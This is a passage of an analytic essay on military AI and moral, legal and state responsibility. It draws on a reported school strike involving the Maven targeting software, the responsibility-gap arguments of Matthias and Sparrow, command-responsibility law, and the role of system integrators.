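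Most public information about AI's role comes from anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account. The site had once been part of a military compound, but it was later walled off and operated openly as a school. The officials blamed faulty intelligence, old images, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and an order for an overwhelming assault that left less time to finalise targets. They also said some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

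Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials' account does not contradict this. Staff can rely on a program to perform a check it was never built for, which is a form of automation bias.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This differs from Bloomberg's account, in which people trusted software to warn them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from a different program or reached different people, but outsiders cannot tell without the inquiry's report.

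Neither account shows that AI decided to strike the school. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, reaches the same conclusion from the reporting up to September. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the site. It also reports that the inquiry was still unpublished in late October and AI's role was unresolved. The retired general David Petraeus gave his opinion that a person had made the final decision.

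A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because it was indiscriminate. That finding does not depend on whether the error began with a person or a program.

If Petraeus is right, a human was in the loop, but the process still failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the most important fact about the building, that children attended school there. Satellite images had shown changes to the site for nearly a decade, and Chennamkulath reports that a note an analyst wrote in 2019 never reached the main database. An officer who looked only at the target file would have seen a military compound, however long she studied it. Bode warns of this danger in concentrating on the last step.

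Someone outside the targeting staff might have provided the most useful check. The Pentagon has teams that map where civilians are and propose safer ways to attack, but none of their members reviewed the Minab site, according to Zee News. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and a person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. These tools could prevent a similar strike, but hurried staff could also rely on them instead of looking at the building themselves.

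## Responsibility: who answers for a decision made with a machine

Four months after American missiles hit the school in Minab, the U.S. government had still not directly accepted blame. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how he took responsibility for a smaller mistake in Afghanistan. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised his men to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that it had been his decision and his responsibility.

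On his account, every source of information had supported the same conclusion, so it isn't obvious that he deserved blame. He took responsibility anyway. "Responsibility" can mean several things, and a machine may be capable of only some of them.

### Kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility only means having contributed to a result, which a machine can do without understanding anything. A storm that blows a drone into a clinic is causally responsible for the damage. So is a classifier whose score of 0.9 leads a commander to strike the wrong vehicle.

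Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Matthias (2004) says in *The responsibility gap* that people are morally responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts about it and can choose freely among alternatives. To be morally responsible, a machine would presumably also have to understand why burning a clinic is wrong and be able to hold fire for that reason. Wood and Rebera count moral responsibility among the capacities that people have and machines lack. A fluent apology from a language model is weak evidence of this capacity, because the model's training text contains many apologies.

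Legal responsibility means liability to a penalty, or to pay compensation, under a legal system. Companies have legal responsibility although they have no minds, so a parliament could give it to machines too, perhaps with a fund to compensate their victims. The machine's owner would have to finance the fund, so the owner would pay indirectly.

Holding somebody responsible also differs from taking responsibility. Other people hold an officer responsible when they demand an explanation, blame her or punish her, whereas she takes responsibility when she acknowledges the act as hers and accepts what follows. If patients died in the clinic, taking responsibility would mean telling the families what she had known and what she had chosen, without using the 0.9 as an excuse. It could last for years. Ramos was still writing about his mistake seventeen years later, although he reports wounds rather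 than deaths.

Software could print the sentence "it was my decision", but it has no career or reputation to lose by doing so.

### Why not punish the machine?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considered whether a robot itself could be punished by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He argued that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If we punished a robot for dropping a bomb and later discovered that a different robot had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had wronged the first one and owed it something, which we don't feel about a missile sent for scrap. If robots ever did meet this condition, armies would lose much of their reason for using them, because the loss of a robot would matter as much as the death of a soldier.

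Punishment has purposes besides making offenders suffer. One is deterrence, but deleting one copy of a program doesn't deter the others. Developers can retrain every copy to stop making the mistake, which is a useful repair, but the victims' families still have nobody to answer to them. Punishment can also express to victims that what happened to them was wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues against the usual view, and this expressive purpose is perhaps the most promising ground for punishing a machine. But if an army publicly destroyed a drone as punishment, the ceremony might distract people from whoever sent the drone.

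### The argument for a gap

Matthias's examples come from civilian life. In one, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. The parents switched it on as the manual instructed, and the manufacturer built a learning robot that worked as intended. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it behaves as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. As Matthias explains it, the operator gains control of the machine through the manual, which describes what it will do, but no manual can fully describe what a machine will do if it changes its own behaviour.

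Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies like vermin.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could control it and foresee what it would do.
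2. Learning systems take control and foresight away from the programmers who build them and the commanders who use them.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the deaths that learning systems cause.

This is the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines and must adapt its morals and laws. Sparrow adds the premise that armies must not use a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible, and concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical.

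Sparrow's aircraft, unlike a drone with an image classifier, has something like beliefs and desires, and it bombs the soldiers for reasons of its own. In 2007 he accepted that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that his objection fails in principle. Critics can argue that if the machine only does what people built and ordered it to do, those people's decisions explain the deaths, and if it is a genuine agent, perhaps it can be responsible itself.

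Sparrow answers that something can fall in between, as child soldiers do. They act independently enough that the adults who send them don't control them, but they are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison is good, though it doesn't leave everybody blameless. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat. He was not charged with each killing they carried out. A court could similarly hold a commander responsible for sending out an unfit machine.

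### How much can people foresee?

The second premise is more plausible for some kinds of AI than for others, as Matthias's own survey shows. It is weakest for expert systems, whose rules people can read, and stronger for opaque neural networks. His argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, because they may change after testing and have to make errors to learn. Armies can avoid this problem by freezing a system's weights, so that they deploy the version they tested. But a frozen network is still opaque, and the enemy can still confront it with something new.

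Foresight is also a matter of degree. If a drone picks the wrong target in 5% of attacks, nobody can predict which attack will go wrong, but over a hundred attacks a mistake is almost certain. Gunners likewise know only roughly how many shells will land off target, and they and their officers still answer for firing near a village. In a footnote about lifts, Matthias rejects this kind of statistical knowledge because a percentage is no guarantee against error, but that seems too hasty. Wood and Rebera point out that using an opaque system may be negligent when its users can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous. An officer who has no idea how a drone behaves near clinics is aware of that ignorance, which is a reason not to release the drone near one.

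*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Somebody who launches a weapon knowing this doesn't choose the individual victims, but can hardly claim that their deaths were unforeseeable.

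On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drone's operators sent it towards a petrol station and its software selected the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks and exploded nearby. The software's role in selecting the target doesn't excuse the operators, who chose the petrol station.

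### Answering for the risk

These cases support the most common reply to Sparrow, that a commander answers for the risk she accepts when she deploys a weapon. Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon like an artillery shell. He argues that the more freely a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. But a weapon that chooses its own targets may still be very reliable. Fairness seems to depend more on whether the commander knew the risk and could have refused to take it. If the manufacturer concealed a fault from her, the manufacturer is to blame.

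Another reply is the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Her consent partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness. She would also have a strong reason to ask for tests before signing, and if no general were willing to sign, the government would have reason to doubt the weapon.

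Navies already work a little like this. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* hit a container ship while its captain was in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The U.S. Navy removed him from command and brought criminal charges against him, which it later withdrew. Officers accept, as part of the job, that they can lose their command over an accident they didn't see. Prison is harder to justify by such prior acceptance, because signing a document beforehand doesn't make an unforeseeable death the signer's moral fault.

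### Gaps without AI

Armies also kill people by mistake without AI, and often nobody faces a criminal penalty. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one.

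AI may still make gaps in accountability more common, even though they also appeared after Kunduz and Kabul. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the idea that such gaps are inevitable. Governments could investigate more independently and make careless attacks a crime, so the gaps after Kunduz and Kabul may reflect their choices more than the nature of war. These cases also don't refute Sparrow, who accepted that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible but objected to weapons that typically have this result. Settling the matter would require comparing how often investigators can identify a person at fault after strikes with and without AI, and no army has published such figures.

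Some responsibility gaps may be tolerable. In 2022 the philosopher John Danaher argued that they can even be welcome, because they spare people the guilt of tragic choices in which every option does harm. This may comfort the officer, but victims' relatives can still need an honest explanation and money to live on. A government can provide both without finding anyone to blame. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance.

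### Criminal law

Heller (2023) and other writers on accountability for autonomous weapons distinguish direct responsibility from command responsibility. Direct responsibility falls on whoever commits or orders a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to attack a military target knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly believes that a vehicle is a rocket launcher does not intend to attack a civilian vehicle, even if she has been careless.

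Judges at the International Criminal Court have held that knowing something will happen means being virtually certain of it. A 5% chance of error in any single strike falls far short of that. National military law can also punish negligence, which matters because the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the court. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that law written for human decisions does not adequately cover autonomous killing, and wants rules that do not depend only on individual intent.

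Command responsibility concerns crimes that subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to show that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime as a result of her failure to control them properly;
2. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
3. she failed to take all the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent it or to bring it before the authorities.

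A drone doesn't satisfy the first condition, because a machine without intentions can't commit a crime. The doctrine covers a commander whose officers use a drone to kill shoppers in a market, but not the case that creates the responsibility gap, in which everybody acts in good faith and the software selects the wrong vehicle. Legislators could write a parallel rule for machines, but judges would have more trouble creating one because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

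"Should have known" would still be a sensible test for opaque systems, including in disciplinary hearings. Nobody could meet a standard that required understanding a network's weights, but a commander can be required to know what a careful commander would find out, such as how the system did in tests and in what conditions. Suppose three crews report in one week that the classifier has scored ambulances as launchers. The commander now knows about the fault, even if no engineer can explain it. If she releases the drone again without an extra check, she can't defend herself by saying the system is opaque.

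Courts have differed on how hard a commander must look for information. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether she already had information that should have alerted her. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, judges of the International Criminal Court read "should have known" as a more active duty to find out. A commander who never asked for the test results might escape liability under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, but her failure to ask would count against her under the one used in Bemba's case.

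Either standard is hard to apply even when the troops are human. The court convicted Bemba in 2016 over murder, rape and looting by soldiers he had sent to the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, mainly because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done from another country to control the soldiers.

### What a state can answer for

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no one can identify the person at fault. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict must pay compensation for breaking the rules if the case demands it. This closes part of the responsibility gap, because a government can't avoid liability by claiming that a drone acted alone.

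A state can deny that it broke a rule by calling a strike a reasonable mistake, because the duty to verify targets requires only what is feasible. Relatives of the victims can seldom sue a foreign state and usually depend on their own government to press the claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, more than seven years after the shooting, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Because taxpayers fund such settlements, the payments put little pressure on the officers and companies whose choices led to the deaths.

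### When the machine only advises

Having a human make the decision doesn't necessarily close the responsibility gap. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot who fires at an icon labelled "hostile" depends on a classification she cannot check in time. Simpson, an Oxford philosopher, extends the problem to whole plans in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. He expects AI to offer commanders "unpredictable brilliance", recommendations that look wrong to experts but turn out to be decisive, like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol.

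He thinks such moves come partly from what a program optimises. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. People often treat a big lead as a sign of safety, so they overlook the better move. In Simpson's military example, software recommends sending a tank into a town where officers would normally send infantry. It may have estimated that few enemy infantry are nearby and that a tank could reach a crucial bridge before the enemy finishes fortifying it. The commander sees only that the plan breaks a basic rule, since tanks are vulnerable in streets.

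Simpson argues that a commander who follows the system's advice may not be to blame if it fails. She can't judge the plan by accepted principles, because it contradicts them, so she can rely only on the system's general record. The people who tested and approved the system were responsible for establishing that record. As long as she follows the guidance on using the system, responsibility shifts from her to them and their institutions. She would also lose the credit for victories. Simpson expects a "post-heroic" kind of war, in which nobody admires generals as people once admired Napoleon.

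Speed can also leave an operator officially responsible for shots she can't assess. Simpson imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a gun engages 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds, which leaves five milliseconds per target. She is in the loop and would be officially responsible, but she can't assess any of the shots. An army that punished her for a mistake would be exploiting her to protect itself. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

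Simpson holds that somebody is always responsible, even if nobody is to blame. An army may weigh the risks to innocent people properly and still kill some of them. But he requires that autonomous weapons put non-combatants at less risk than an army without them would, and at as little risk as technology allows.

The argument works well for the gun but less well for the plan, because a commander with a few hours can find out more than the system's average record. She can send scouts to look for enemy infantry in the town, and if they find any, she is to blame if she still sends the tank. Simpson accepts that she must confirm that the circumstances suit the system, but he treats this as nearly all she has to do. The enemy keeps changing those circumstances, so she would have to check them again every day, which is a large part of commanding.

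Simpson himself points out that a surprising plan moves risk from some soldiers to others. Suppose the staff's plan gives each of 1,000 soldiers a 1% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is ten. The software's plan cuts the risk to 0.4% for 900 of them but raises it to 4% for 100 tank crew. The expected number of deaths falls to 7.6, but the crews' risk quadruples. The software's good record of winning battles doesn't show that this exchange is fair, and a commander who accepts it still has to answer to the crews.

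Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the whole process that leads to an attack, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. This would also help with Simpson's problem, because the people who test and approve systems would know in advance what they had to answer for.

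### The people between developers and commanders

Some of that responsibility falls on people who rarely appear in the debate. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term "integrators" for the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but armies also need integrators for decisions about strikes. Integrators have to explain to developers what commanders need, and to commanders what the system's output means. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame either a design fault or user error, and overlook failures in how the system was integrated.

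Müller and colleagues illustrate such a failure with Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. In 1943 the Japanese trusted their code enough to transmit the full itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto's flight. The Americans decoded the message and shot down his plane. With better integration, users would have learned to send as little as possible. The example slightly understates the developers' responsibility, since American codebreakers had also found weaknesses in the code.

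In the clinic case, an integrator might decide whether the screen shows a bare 0.9 or adds that only about a third of such vehicles in this district are launchers. Several people would then have something to answer for:

| Person | What they control | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training images and tests | Not looking for likely errors |
| Approving official | Where units may use the classifier | Approving it for districts unlike the tests |
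| Integrator | What the screen shows | Leaving out what 0.9 means here |
| Commander | Whether to strike | Ignoring the clinic or a known fault |

Sharing responsibility in this way answers much of the argument for a responsibility gap, because each person can foresee and control something, but it also makes responsibility easier to evade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that responsibility is harder to assign when the system is more complex. It also becomes harder to assign as time passes, which the legal scholar Laurie Blank calls "temporal accountability collapse", according to Responsible Statecraft. A classification error made while training a model may cause a strike years later, when the link is hard to see. Armies could make the link easier to trace by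 recording who labelled the data, who approved each version and what warnings they gave.

It is also unfair to hold integrators responsible for decisions they have no power to change. Müller and colleagues warn that senior officers and politicians can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, so some will keep quiet about risks. They recommend treating integration as a senior, safety-critical job, with compulsory training, documentation and accountability rules. If an integrator warns in writing that a screen is misleading and a general orders her to leave it unchanged, the general should answer for the result.

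The strike might still kill the patients even if all four people in the table do their jobs well. A responsibility gap remains in that case, but it is much narrower than the one Matthias and Sparrow describe.

### When refusing AI is irresponsible

An army may have to answer for leaving AI unused as well as for using it. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, but he thinks AI that compared his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. If a platoon leader today had such a tool, knew it worked and left it switched off, the wounded men could reasonably hold that against her.

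The law lends this some support. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If a commander has a classifier that reliably spots ambulances her officers miss, consulting it may be one of those precautions, though this doesn't oblige every army to buy one.

Simpson goes further. He thinks commanders have a duty to follow an AI's plan if the army knows it would achieve the aim with less risk to soldiers and civilians. He considers an objection from medicine, where a patient may reject a computer's recommendation because nobody can explain it, even if her health suffers. Simpson replies that a commander, unlike the patient, is risking other people's lives, and so may not accept more deaths for the sake of an explanation. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also took the ethical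 case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings more seriously than many critics do, though he still found something wrong with it.

Simpson's duty depends on the condition "and the army knows this", but public trials have not yet shown that any system produces better plans in war, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. An explanation can also help the army judge a plan, since the stated reasons sometimes reveal a mistake. The duty is more plausible for narrow tasks that an army can test thoroughly, such as checking whether a building on a target list has become a school.

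A lower error rate may also fail to save lives if AI makes strikes easier. Suppose a staff without AI carries out 500 strikes and hits the wrong target in 4% of them, making 20 mistakes. If AI lowers the rate to 2%, the same number of strikes leads to 10 mistakes, and refusing the software looks irresponsible. But if the staff now finds enough targets for 2,000 strikes, it makes 40 mistakes, twice as many as without AI. Some of the extra strikes might shorten the war, and that would have to count too.

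In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), Elke Schwarz proposes asking whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons comply with the law. A government that defends AI as a way to protect civilians should therefore publish the number of strikes and civilian deaths along with the error rate.
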